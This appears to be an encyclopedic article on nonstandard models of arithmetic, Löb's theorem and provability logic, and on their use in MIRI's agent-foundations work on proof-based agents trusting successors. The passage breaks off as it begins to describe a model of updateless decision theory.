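# Nonstandard models of arithmetic in agent foundations

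## Models of arithmetic with extra numbers

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the usual list of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The natural numbers satisfy these axioms, but so do other structures that contain all the natural numbers and further elements larger than any of them. Logicians call these structures nonstandard models of arithmetic and have studied them since the 1930s. In the 2010s they also became a tool in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers, mostly in work around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Writers there used them to explain why a formal system cannot trust its own proofs, how an agent that decides by proving theorems evaluates actions it will not take, and what a probability over unproved sentences ranges over.

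### First-order logic and the Peano axioms

First-order logic is a formal language with connectives (and, or, not, implies) and two quantifiers, "for all x" (∀x) and "there is an x" (∃x). Its variables stand only for individual objects, not for sets of objects, and nearly everything below follows from that restriction.

PA adds symbols for zero, successor, addition and multiplication. A few axioms give the basic rules: 0 is not the successor of anything, different numbers have different successors, and addition and multiplication obey their usual step-by-step definitions. The rest of PA is induction. For each formula φ(x) there is a separate axiom:

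[φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(x+1))] → ∀x φ(x)

There are infinitely many of these axioms because, without variables for sets, no single sentence can cover every property at once.

In the dialogue *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, uses induction to rule out a loop of extra numbers. Suppose that besides the ordinary numbers there were three objects A, B and C, where B is the successor of A, C is the successor of B, and A is the successor of C. The successor rules alone permit this. Let φ(x) be "x ≠ x+3". It is true of 0, because 0 is not a successor. If it is true of x, it is true of x+1, because x+1 = x+4 would give x = x+3. By induction it is true of every number, but in the loop A = A+3, so PA excludes the loop.

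A model of a set of sentences is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol, in which all the sentences are true. Gitman (2015), in *Introduction to nonstandard models of arithmetic*, compares PA with the group axioms. The integers under addition satisfy the group axioms, and so do the six permutations of three objects. Algebraists want the group axioms to have many different models, but Peano had one structure in mind, the standard model N.

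By Gödel's completeness theorem, a sentence is provable from some axioms exactly when it is true in every model of them. Equivalently, every consistent set of sentences has a model. (If φ has no proof from the axioms, then the axioms together with "not φ" are consistent, so they have a model, and φ is false in it.) This implies the compactness theorem, which states that a set of sentences has a model if every finite subset of it has one. If the whole set had no model, it would be inconsistent, and a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of its sentences, so those sentences would have no model either.

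### Building a nonstandard model

We can extend PA with a new constant c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on, one for each natural number. Any finite part of this enlarged list contains only finitely many of the new axioms, so N is a model of that part if c names a large enough number. By compactness, the whole list therefore has a model M. PA is true in M, and M has an element c above every natural number.

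The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to PA. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonstandard Models of True Arithmetic* starts instead from true arithmetic, the set of all sentences true in N, and the same steps work. So even taking every arithmetical truth as an axiom does not rule out nonstandard models.

The ordinary numbers come first in M, and all the extra elements lie above them, because for each ordinary number n, PA proves that anything below n+1 is one of 0, 1, ..., n. Every element has a successor, and every element except 0 has a predecessor, so c has neighbours c+1, c+2, ... and c−1, c−2, .... None of these is an ordinary number, since c would then be one too. Together with c, they form a block ordered like the integers.

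One block is not enough, because M must also have sums and halves:

- The element c + c is larger than c + n for every ordinary n, since c itself is larger than n. It lies in a higher block.
- PA proves that every number is even or odd, so some d satisfies d + d = c or d + d + 1 = c. This d is not ordinary, since doubling an ordinary number gives another. It is also below c − n for every ordinary n, so it lies in a lower block.
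- Given elements a < b in different blocks, the difference b − a is nonstandard, and so is half of it. Adding that half to a gives an element in a third block, between the two.

So there is no lowest or highest block, and between any two blocks there is another. Cantor proved that all countable orders of this kind are copies of the rational numbers. Every countable nonstandard model therefore has the same order: the natural numbers, followed by copies of the integers arranged like the rationals. *Nonstandard free groups* (2026) writes it as N + QZ.

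A nonstandard model of PA can't consist of N and a single extra chain, because PA has addition and the argument from c + c rules this out. Popular accounts often draw that picture, which is a model of the bare successor rules but not of PA. An early version of Yudkowsky's dialogue gave some readers the wrong impression on this point, and Yudkowsky revised the text after they objected.

*Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) notes that there are as many countable nonstandard models as there are real numbers. These models share the same order but differ in how their elements add and multiply.

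### Overspill and Tennenbaum's theorem

No formula is true in M of exactly the ordinary numbers, so none can be used to exclude the extra ones. Suppose φ(x) were such a formula. It would be true of 0, and whenever it was true of x it would be true of x+1, because the successor of an ordinary number is ordinary. The induction axiom for φ is true in M, so φ would be true of everything in M, including the nonstandard element c, which is a contradiction. Therefore any formula true of all the ordinary numbers is also true of some nonstandard element, a result called overspill.

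The nonstandard elements of M have no least member, because subtracting 1 from any of them gives another nonstandard element. Gitman raises the puzzle of how this fits with induction, which textbooks treat as equivalent to the principle that every nonempty set of numbers has a least member. The two are compatible because induction in PA covers only the sets that some formula defines, and no formula defines the set of nonstandard elements.

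A computer can represent the order of a countable nonstandard model by storing each extra element as a pair (q, m), where the rational q gives the block and the integer m gives the place within it. Comparing two pairs is easy, and so is adding an ordinary number: (q, m) + n = (q, m+n). But no algorithm can add extra elements to each other in general. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that N is the only countable model of PA that is computable. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (2023) explains that a model is computable if natural numbers can code its elements in such a way that an algorithm can add and multiply them. In a countable nonstandard model, no coding by natural numbers makes either addition or multiplication computable.

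A single nonstandard number can store an infinite amount of information. An ordinary number codes a finite set through its binary digits. For example, 1288 codes {3, 8, 10} because 1288 = 2³ + 2⁸ + 2¹⁰. A nonstandard number has nonstandardly many digits, so its digits in the ordinary places can code an infinite set. Some of these sets are not computable. To see this, fix a nonstandard number d in a nonstandard model M of PA, and let C be the set of ordinary n for which "program n outputs 0 within d steps" is true in M. Every program that really outputs 0 is in C, and no program that really outputs 1 is. By a classical result in computability theory, no algorithm can separate those two groups of programs, so C is not computable. PA proves that, up to any bound, some number has the digit 1 in exactly the places that meet the condition defining C. Taking a nonstandard bound gives an element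 a of M that codes all of C in its ordinary places.

Now suppose that an algorithm could add in M. We could then find digit n of a by searching for an element y and an ordinary remainder r below 2ⁿ⁺¹ such that the sum of r and 2ⁿ⁺¹ copies of y is a. The search always succeeds, and r determines the digit. We could therefore compute C, which is impossible.

A person or a program can therefore prove theorems about a nonstandard model but cannot compute its addition or multiplication. However, Pakhomov (2022), in *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem*, restated PA using different basic symbols, with each theory's symbols definable from the other's, and the restated theory has a computable nonstandard model. Addition and multiplication, once translated back, are still uncomputable in that model. Pakhomov also proved that no such restatement of true arithmetic has a computable nonstandard model.

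### Models that agree with N and models that disagree

Nonstandard models exist for two separate reasons, and the difference matters a good deal for agent foundations.

Applying compactness to true arithmetic yields models that contain extra numbers but agree with N on every arithmetical sentence. Gödel's incompleteness theorems yield models that disagree with N on some sentences. The usual example is Con(PA), the sentence "no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction". Con(PA) is true in N, but PA neither proves nor refutes it. So PA together with "not Con(PA)" is consistent, and by the completeness theorem it has a model. Some element of that model satisfies the formula for encoding such a proof. No ordinary number does, so the element is nonstandard.

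Adding Con(PA) to PA removes every model in which Con(PA) is false, but no set of true first-order axioms, however large, removes a model that agrees with N. If PA could settle every arithmetical question, the models that disagree with N would not exist, but those that agree with it still would. The term "nonstandard model" also varies in meaning, which adds to the confusion. Burgess (2012), in *Nonstandard Models*, reserves it for models of true arithmetic, while Gitman applies it to any model of PA other than N.

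Popular accounts tend not to distinguish nonstandard models that agree with N on every sentence of arithmetic from those that don't. In *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* the learner guesses that a formula true of 0 and all its ordinary successors must also be true along the extra chains. The teacher says this is wrong because a machine that never halts might halt at some nonstandard time. But the learner is right about models that agree with N. If a formula φ of arithmetic is true of every ordinary number, then "for all x, φ(x)" is true in N, and hence in the model too. Every nonstandard model has extra chains, but such halting times occur only in models that disagree with N. The arguments in agent foundations depend on sentences that PA leaves undecided, so they rely on the models that disagree.

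### The second-order proposal

Second-order logic adds the missing variables for sets, or equivalently for properties. Induction then becomes one sentence:

∀P {[P(0) ∧ ∀x (P(x) → P(x+1))] → ∀x P(x)}

On the intended reading, P ranges over every set of elements, whether or not a formula defines it. If P is the set of ordinary numbers in M, it contains 0 and the successor of each of its members but not c, so the axiom is false in M. Richard Dedekind proved in the nineteenth century that any two structures satisfying the successor rules and this axiom are copies of each other.

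Yudkowsky built an account of mathematical meaning on this theorem. *Logical Pinpointing* (2012) is a conversation with an imaginary logician who has a full command of logic but has never heard of numbers. It concludes that axioms serve to fix which structure a speaker is talking about, and that second-order induction narrows the candidates to one. The later dialogue contrasts first-order and second-order induction using someone who answers yes or no to each number, with yes for 0 and for the successor of any number that gets a yes, but no for at least one number. Accepting first-order induction means believing that no compactly describable rule gives such answers, while accepting second-order induction means believing that nobody could ever give them, even by answering at random.

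Dedekind's theorem is undisputed, but there is disagreement about what it achieves. One difficulty is that second-order logic has no complete proof procedure. Richard Zach (2006) explains why in *Incompleteness of Second-Order Logic*. For every sentence φ of arithmetic, there is a second-order sentence that is valid exactly when φ is true in N. Roughly, it says "φ holds in every structure that satisfies the second-order axioms". A procedure that listed all the valid second-order sentences would therefore give us a list of all the truths of arithmetic, and Gödel proved that no procedure can list those.

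The economist Steven Landsburg had dismissed the second-order route in April 2012, in *That Does Not Compute*, and answered Yudkowsky directly that November in *Accounting for Numbers* (2012). On Landsburg's view, logic draws conclusions from the form of sentences alone. Given that all bachelors are unmarried and that Walter is a bachelor, one can infer that Walter is unmarried without knowing what either word means. In second-order logic, however, one must already understand what "all properties" means to work out what follows. Yudkowsky wanted to derive the meaning of number words from inference, but Landsburg replied that in second-order logic "meaning comes first". Landsburg added that Dedekind's theorem relies on a substantial amount of set theory, so the account has to assume sets to avoid assuming numbers.

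Landsburg goes too far when he also writes that no computer can check a second-order proof, since second-order logic has ordinary rules of proof and a computer can check each step. But no computer can derive everything that follows on the intended reading, and the objection is still serious in that weaker form.

Leon Henkin gave second-order logic a semantics that fits its rules of proof. In a Henkin model, the set variables range over a collection of sets that must include every set a formula defines but need not include all sets. *Tracing Internal Categoricity* (2020) states that a second-order sentence is provable exactly when it is true in all Henkin models. Completeness and compactness both hold for this semantics, so the argument with the constant c works as before. It produces a Henkin model that has extra numbers but still satisfies second-order induction, because the set of ordinary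 numbers is not in the collection.

Unlike first-order PA, second-order logic proves that all structures satisfying the number axioms within any one Henkin model are copies of each other, a property known as internal categoricity. But as *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux* (2026) points out, two different Henkin models can have natural numbers with different structures. A mathematician whose universe was a Henkin model with extra numbers would prove the same uniqueness theorem and could not tell from it that the extra numbers were there.

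Yudkowsky's defenders can insist that they mean all sets, not just those in some Henkin collection. Button and Walsh (2015), in *Structure and Categoricity*, observe that the distinction between the two readings already uses abstract mathematical concepts, so anyone who doubts that those concepts have a fixed meaning can reinterpret the distinction too. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes raise the suspicion that the move is "Enron-style accounting", which relabels a problem about mathematical terms as one about logical terms. But the doubt also extends to proofs, since a sceptic who gives up the ordinary notion of "finite" can no longer say what counts as a proof in PA. Landsburg remarks that anyone who understands what a proof is already understands sequences, and so knows a lot about numbers.

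The outcome of this debate changes little for a reasoner that searches for proofs, because it can use only the rules of proof. Second-order rules do prove more than PA. Yudkowsky's example is the theorem that Goodstein sequences, which can grow enormously before they shrink, always reach 0. But the second-order axioms and rules are still a computable system, so Gödel's theorems apply to it too. The system proves Con(PA) but not its own consistency, and the sentence expressing its consistency is false in some Henkin models.

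## Proofs of nonstandard length and Löb's theorem

The sentences of PA are about numbers, but a number can encode a proof, so some sentences amount to claims about what PA can prove. Con(PA) is one example. Another is "if PA proves φ, then φ", which PA proves only when it proves φ. This is Löb's theorem, and it is why a proof-based agent has trouble trusting its own proofs.

### Proofs as numbers

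A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas. Each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference, and the last is the theorem. Gödel turned such a list into a number by giving each symbol a positive number and storing sequences as the exponents of successive primes. The sequence 3, 1, 2 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, and factoring 600 recovers it. A formula is a sequence of symbols and a proof is a sequence of formulas, so both have numbers.

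A program can check whether y encodes a proof of the formula with number x, and arithmetic can express anything that a program can check, so there is a formula Prf(y, x) for this relation. For any particular ordinary numbers y and x, PA proves Prf(y, x) if it is true and proves its negation if it is false. The sentence □φ is "there is a y such that Prf(y, ⌜φ⌝)", where ⌜φ⌝ is the number of φ. Con(PA) is the sentence "not □⊥", where ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

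In N, the variable y ranges only over ordinary numbers, so □φ is true in N exactly when PA proves φ. In a nonstandard model, y may be nonstandard, so □φ can be true even if PA does not prove φ.

### A machine that halts at a nonstandard time

Suppose a machine goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and halts if it finds one that encodes a PA proof of ⊥. "The machine halts" is then the sentence □⊥, or "not Con(PA)". Since PA is consistent, the machine never halts.

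For each ordinary n, PA proves that the machine is still running after checking n. But PA doesn't prove that the machine runs forever, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with computable axioms that includes PA can prove its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses the same formula, "x does not code a proof of ⊥", to show that PA may prove every instance of a generalisation without proving the generalisation.

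Let K be a model of PA in which Con(PA) is false. Only a nonstandard number can encode the contradiction in K, so the machine halts there at a nonstandard time h. It is still running at time h − 1, which is also nonstandard.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls PA plus "not Con(PA)" a "self-hating theory". In *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, he imagines asking its axioms which number X encodes the supposed proof of a contradiction. In this imagined exchange, the axioms never name an ordinary number. When asked whether X is above or below 10^500,000, they answer "above", because if they answered "below", one could check all the smaller numbers and find no such proof. Each further answer is consistent with the earlier ones, and the numbers these answers describe make up a nonstandard model.

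The machine can't halt in a model that agrees with N on every sentence. An ultrapower of N is one such model. Its elements are infinite sequences of ordinary numbers, added and multiplied position by position. An ultrafilter sorts the sets of positions into large and small so that every finite set is small, exactly one of any set and its complement is large, any set containing a large set is large, and the intersection of two large sets is large. Two sequences count as the same element if they agree on a large set of positions. By a theorem of Jerzy Łoś, a formula is true of given elements exactly when it is true of their entries at a large set of positions.

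nLab's *nonstandard model of arithmetic* calls the elements of such a model hypernatural numbers. The sequence c = (0, 1, 2, 3, ...) is one of them. It is larger than any ordinary n, because its entries exceed n at all but finitely many positions. To find out what the machine is doing at time c, look at each position in turn. At position n the question is whether the machine is running at the ordinary time n, and it always is. So it is running at time c, and the same argument works for every other element. The ultrapower contains nonstandard times, but the machine doesn't halt at any of them.

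### Arbital's explanation

Arbital was an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped create, and its pages are now on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In 2016, Jaime Sevilla Molina wrote most of its material on provability.

*Proof of Löb's theorem* (Sevilla Molina, 2016) begins with an argument that appears to prove something absurd. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then I am Santa Claus". Suppose that S is provable. Combining its proof with the fact that S is provable gives a proof of "I am Santa Claus". If whatever is provable is true, then I am Santa Claus. We have derived "I am Santa Claus" from the supposition that S is provable, and that derivation is a proof of S. So S is provable, and by the same steps I am Santa Claus.

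Arithmetic does contain self-referential sentences like S. Sevilla Molina attributes the error to the step from "provable" to "true". The provability formula requires only that some number y encode a proof, and y might be nonstandard and encode "a nonstandard proof of infinitely many steps". The companion page, *Standard provability predicate* (2016), gives the same reason why "□φ implies φ" is not always a theorem of PA.

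That page has a link to more information about nonstandard models of arithmetic, but the link has no target, and there is no sign that anyone wrote the intended page. Arbital's explanation is therefore only a few sentences long, and it leaves out a step. PA fails to prove "□φ implies φ" if □φ is true and φ is false in some model of PA. The existence of nonstandard numbers doesn't guarantee such a model. The ultrapower contains nonstandard numbers, yet "□φ implies φ" is true there for every φ, as it is in N.

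The explanation is also loose in several details. A footnote uses "ω-inconsistency" for the case where □φ is true in a model but no ordinary number encodes a proof of φ. The term actually describes theories. A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some formula A, it proves "there is an x such that A(x)" and also proves "not A(n)" for each ordinary n. PA plus "not Con(PA)" is consistent but ω-inconsistent, since it proves that the machine halts and, for each ordinary time, that it hasn't halted by then. All models of an ω-inconsistent theory are nonstandard, but a nonstandard model need not be a model of such a theory. For example, the same sentences are true in the ultrapower as in N, and they form an ω-consistent theory.

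A nonstandard proof has infinitely many steps only when viewed from outside the model. Inside K, the proof that the machine finds has a first line, a last line and a length that is a number like any other, because PA proves that every encoded proof has these features. It is therefore wrong to picture a chain of reasoning that goes back forever and never reaches an axiom.

Length alone is also not enough to produce the contradiction. For every finite list of its own axioms, PA proves that no contradiction follows from that list. This is therefore true in K, where it also covers proofs of nonstandard length. So the proof in K must use something that is an axiom in K but isn't on any such list, namely an instance of induction for a nonstandard formula, which no one could write down.

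Arbital's *Löb's theorem* calls the result PA's "problem of self-trust" and concludes that PA can't prove "□φ implies φ" when φ is false. That is correct but too narrow, because PA can't prove the implication for any φ that it doesn't prove, true or false. For example, Con(PA) is true, but PA doesn't prove "□Con(PA) implies Con(PA)". In K, a proof of a contradiction extends to a proof of anything, so □Con(PA) is true there and Con(PA) is false.

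### The syntactic proof

The usual proof of Löb's theorem makes the Santa Claus argument precise and keeps the doubtful step as an assumption. It uses three facts about □, which Löb distilled from a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. Logicians call them the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- **D2.** PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **D3.** PA proves □A → □□A.

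D1 holds because a real proof is encoded by an ordinary number, and PA can verify that this number encodes it. D2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A, then adding B as the last line, gives a proof of B. D3 is D1 formalized inside PA. According to the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*, its full proof takes about a dozen tedious pages.

The self-reference comes from the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x), there is a sentence B such that PA proves that B is equivalent to A(⌜B⌝).

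Now assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA proves each of these lines:

1. S ↔ (□S → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(S → (□S → φ)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □S → (□□S → □φ), from line 2 by using D2 twice.
4. □S → □□S, by D3.
5. □S → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □S → φ, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. S, from lines 1 and 6.
8. □S, from line 7 by D1.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

Löb published the theorem in 1955 to answer a question from Leon Henkin. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. Since PA proves □H → H, Löb's theorem implies that PA proves H.

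Given a proof of □φ → φ, a program can follow the nine lines to write out a proof of φ. PA can also carry out the argument about itself, which yields the formalised version □(□φ → φ) → □φ. If φ is ⊥, then S is Gödel's sentence, and the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Theory Loeb*, a computer-checked version in the Archive of Formal Proofs, proves Löb's theorem by replacing "not" with "implies φ" throughout the proofs of Gödel's theorems.

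The recipe uses very little about proofs. As Sevilla Molina points out, it works for any predicate that satisfies the three conditions, even "x = x", which is true of everything. (For that predicate, the assumption is already equivalent to φ.) This generality is useful, but it makes the result hard to understand. PA is sound, so "□φ implies φ" is true in N for every φ, and the nine lines don't show how it could ever be false.

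### The model-theoretic proof

The second proof supplies the models in which it is false. Suppose that PA doesn't prove φ.

1. Let T be PA plus "not φ". T is consistent, since otherwise PA would prove φ.
2. By Gödel's second theorem, T doesn't prove its own consistency. So T plus "T is inconsistent" has a model M.
3. φ is false in M, because "not φ" is an axiom of T.
4. Some element of M encodes a proof of a contradiction from PA and "not φ". PA proves that any such proof can be turned into a PA proof of φ. So □φ is true in M.

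"□φ implies φ" is therefore false in M, which is a model of PA, so PA doesn't prove it.

The model depends on φ. K works for ⊥, for Con(PA) and for any other sentence that is false in K. It doesn't work for "the machine halts", which PA also doesn't prove, because that sentence is true in K. For this φ, T is PA plus Con(PA), and step 2 gives a different model J. The machine never halts in J, even at nonstandard times, but some nonstandard element of J encodes a proof that it halts.

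Step 4 needs some care because it moves from proofs in T to proofs in PA. Sevilla Molina's *Gödel II and Löb's theorem* derives the theorem along the same lines but skips this point. It applies Gödel's theorem to the theory with "not φ" added, while its provability predicate still belongs to the original theory. The missing step is that PA proves that "T is inconsistent" and □φ are equivalent.

Aaronson gives the argument without mentioning models, using set theory in place of PA and the Riemann hypothesis as φ. Suppose set theory proves that if the hypothesis is provable, then it is true. Then set theory plus the negation of the hypothesis proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Set theory therefore already proves the hypothesis. Aaronson suggests the name "You-Had-The-Mojo-All-Along Theorem" for the theorem.

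According to Koskensilta (2012), *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, Craig Smoryński credits this derivation to Saul Kripke, who showed it to colleagues in 1967, while Torkel Franzén credits it to Georg Kreisel.

Aaronson's version shows that the derivation doesn't depend on models. Models add a description of the failure, which is that PA can't rule out a situation where φ is false and a nonstandard number passes every test for encoding a proof of φ. The model-theoretic proof is short only because it takes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as given. The usual proof of that theorem uses the diagonal lemma and the derivability conditions, so the model-theoretic proof still relies on self-reference indirectly.

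### Provability logic

Many facts about □ follow from a small logic called GL, after Gödel and Löb. GL has the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not", the principle □(A → B) → (□A → □B), a rule for inferring □A once A is proved, and Löb's axiom, □(□A → A) → □A. D3 follows from these. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures every such fact that PA can prove. A formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences and reading □ as provability in PA. A program can decide whether a formula is a theorem of GL, but no program can decide whether a sentence is a theorem of PA.

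GL also has a possible-worlds semantics. A model has a finite set of worlds and an accessibility relation that is transitive and never relates a world to itself. □A is true at a world if A is true at every world accessible from it. To see why Löb's axiom holds, suppose that □(□A → A) is true at a world w but □A is not. Then A is false at some world accessible from w. Since the relation is transitive and there are finitely many worlds and no loops, we can choose such a world v so that A is true at every world accessible from v. Then □A is true at v. But □A → A is also true at v, because v is accessible from w, so A is true at v, a contradiction.

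These worlds can be nonstandard models of PA. In *A new perspective on the arithmetical completeness of GL*, Henk counts one model as accessible from another if the second can define the first inside itself, together with a formula for truth in it. Every model can define a copy of itself, so without the requirement of a truth formula, every model would be accessible from itself and "□φ implies φ" would always be true. Henk proves that any finite arrangement of worlds for GL has a counterpart made of nonstandard models of PA. Solovay's theorem follows, although the proof reuses the hardest part of Solovay's own.

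No model is accessible from K in this arrangement. The machine halts in K, so □⊥ is true there, which means that ⊥ would have to be true in every model accessible from K. But ⊥ is not true in any model. Other models are accessible from J, and the machine halts in all of them.

### Replacing proofs with models

Berarducci and Mamino (2021), in *Provability Logic*, go further and define □ without mentioning proofs. They consider models of PA whose elements are the ordinary numbers, usually with a different addition and multiplication, and whose set of true formulas has a Σ⁰₂ definition in arithmetic. A Σ⁰₂ definition has the form "there is an x such that for all y, C holds", where C is a condition that a program can check. A single number can encode such a definition, so PA can express "n encodes a Σ⁰₂-model of PA". They then define □φ as "φ is true in every Σ⁰₂-model of PA".

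This □ is provably equivalent to the usual one, but they prove the derivability conditions directly, without relying on that equivalence. For D1, suppose that PA doesn't prove □φ. Then □φ is false in some model X of PA, so X has an element y that, by the standards of X, encodes a model in which φ is false. If y is nonstandard, it doesn't encode a model in the ordinary sense. But X and y together still determine which ordinary formulas count as true, and these formulas describe a real model Z of PA. Since φ is false in Z, PA doesn't prove φ.

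D3 requires the same construction inside PA, where a model of PA that exists within another model has to yield a model in its own right. Here we cannot set aside the nonstandard formulas, which may have a nonstandard number of parameters. Berarducci and Mamino describe handling them as the most delicate part of the proof.

With this definition, Con(PA) becomes "PA has a Σ⁰₂-model", and K is a model of PA in which no element encodes a model of PA. In K, every sentence, including ⊥, is therefore "true in every encoded model", because there is no encoded model in which it could fail. So "□⊥ implies ⊥" is false in K, and the explanation doesn't involve a nonstandard proof. Berarducci and Mamino still use self-reference, through the diagonal lemma, to obtain a sentence G equivalent to "not □G". They then show in the standard way that PA neither proves nor refutes the existence of a Σ⁰₂-model of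 PA.

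## Agents that choose and trust by proof

In 2015 Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI wrote an introduction explaining why so many MIRI papers cite Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955. MIRI's *New report* describes the theorem as a simple example of the self-reference that arises when a program reasons about a world that includes its own output. An agent does this when it decides whether to build a successor that reasons as it does, and whenever it considers what would follow from each of its possible actions.

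### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent has a goal G and takes an action b only after it proves in PA that b leads to G, written b → G. The agent is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's future actions, because it doesn't know what situations the successor will meet. It needs a general argument: the successor will take b only if PA proves b → G, so b → G is true, so any action the successor takes will lead to G.

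The middle step goes from □(b → G) to b → G. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this implication only for actions b where it already proves b → G. For any other action, there is a model of PA in which a nonstandard number encodes a proof of b → G, but the agent takes b and G fails. The agent can't rule out such models, so it can't approve the successor, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

The same difficulty affects trust in other reasoners. The agent might find a theorem prover that also uses PA, check that it works correctly, and see a useful lemma on its screen. The agent can then prove that PA proves the lemma, but it can't conclude from this that the lemma is true.

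At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, participants discussed a partial remedy from the mathematician Nik Weaver. The agent may act if it proves that an action is safe, or proves that PA proves this, or proves that PA proves that PA proves this, and so on for any finite number of layers. Because PA is sound, the extra layers do no harm, and the agent can now use the lemma. But if the theorem prover also accepts lemmas by this relaxed standard and doesn't display the number of layers, the agent knows only that some number n of layers is enough. In a nonstandard model, n may be nonstandard, and counting down from such an n one layer at a time never reaches a reasoner who proved the lemma itself. The problem disappears if the prover displays n.

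### A descending sequence of theories

An agent can also trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. PA plus Con(PA), for example, proves that PA is consistent. But if each generation gives up one consistency axiom and the first agent starts with a hundred, the hundredth successor has none. To avoid this, we need an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., each of which proves that the next is consistent.

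Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a "waterfall" of this kind in 2013. In the simplest version, each theory Tₙ consists of PA plus the axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. This definition is circular, since each theory refers to the next, but Stiennon notes in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies it.

The theories in that simplest form are all inconsistent, because PA proves that every Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). Let φ be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves φ. Each Tₙ includes PA, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ is inconsistent. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ.

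The way out is a sequence in which each Tₙ does prove Con(Tₙ₊₁) but PA can't prove that they all do. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes one that Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found at the December 2013 workshop. It uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let ψ(n) be "n does not encode a ZFC proof of a contradiction". Then Tₙ is PA plus a single axiom:

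ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)

If ZFC is consistent, then for each ordinary n, PA proves ψ(n), so Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). PA can't prove the single statement that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would be a proof that ZFC is consistent.

To show that these theories are consistent, Fallenstein first reasons inside ZFC:

1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the least number that encodes a contradiction.
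2. ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom of Tₙ is trivially true and Tₙ is equivalent to PA.
3. Tₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to PA + Con(PA), Tₙ₋₂ to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on up to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent.
4. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". Equivalently, it proves "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".

If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove this from the derivation of the contradiction, and would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem a consistent theory can't do. So T₀ is consistent. The later theories are too, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent. Since every Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, the extra axiom of each Tₙ is true in N, so the theories are also sound.

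The number n in step 1 exists only in models where ZFC is inconsistent, and it is nonstandard there. In such a model, the sequence passes through every Tₙ with a standard index and reaches plain PA at a nonstandard position, whereas in N it never reaches plain PA. The earlier Löbian argument doesn't apply because PA can't rule out that the sequence reaches plain PA at a nonstandard position. The consistency proof itself doesn't refer to models.

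An agent that uses Tₙ can trust a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁ if the goal is for something to hold at every time, such as "the world is not destroyed", and a program can check whether it holds at any given time. If Tₙ₊₁ proved a false claim of this kind, the claim would fail at some time, and Tₙ₊₁ would also prove that it fails then, so Tₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Consistency alone doesn't justify trust in a claim that something will eventually happen, because a consistent theory can prove such a claim when the event occurs only at nonstandard times.

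Logicians had found sequences like this earlier. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with the first result, which answered a question from Haim Gaifman. They also describe computable sequences in which each theory proves that the next is right about every claim of the form "for every x there is a y such that C", where a program can check C. No computable sequence of sound theories can do this for claims with one more alternation of quantifiers ("for every x there is a y such that for every z"), so none can have each theory prove the full soundness of the next. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had a consistent version of the waterfall in which each theory did prove the full soundness of the next, and its theories were unsound.

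### Choosing by proof

In Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1,000, and a second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the second box alone (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) represents the problem as a program U that runs the agent's program A twice, once to fill the boxes and once to compute the payoff. In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent asks what would follow if its algorithm gave a certain output everywhere it runs. The halting oracle is an imaginary device that the agent can use to check whether PA proves a given sentence.

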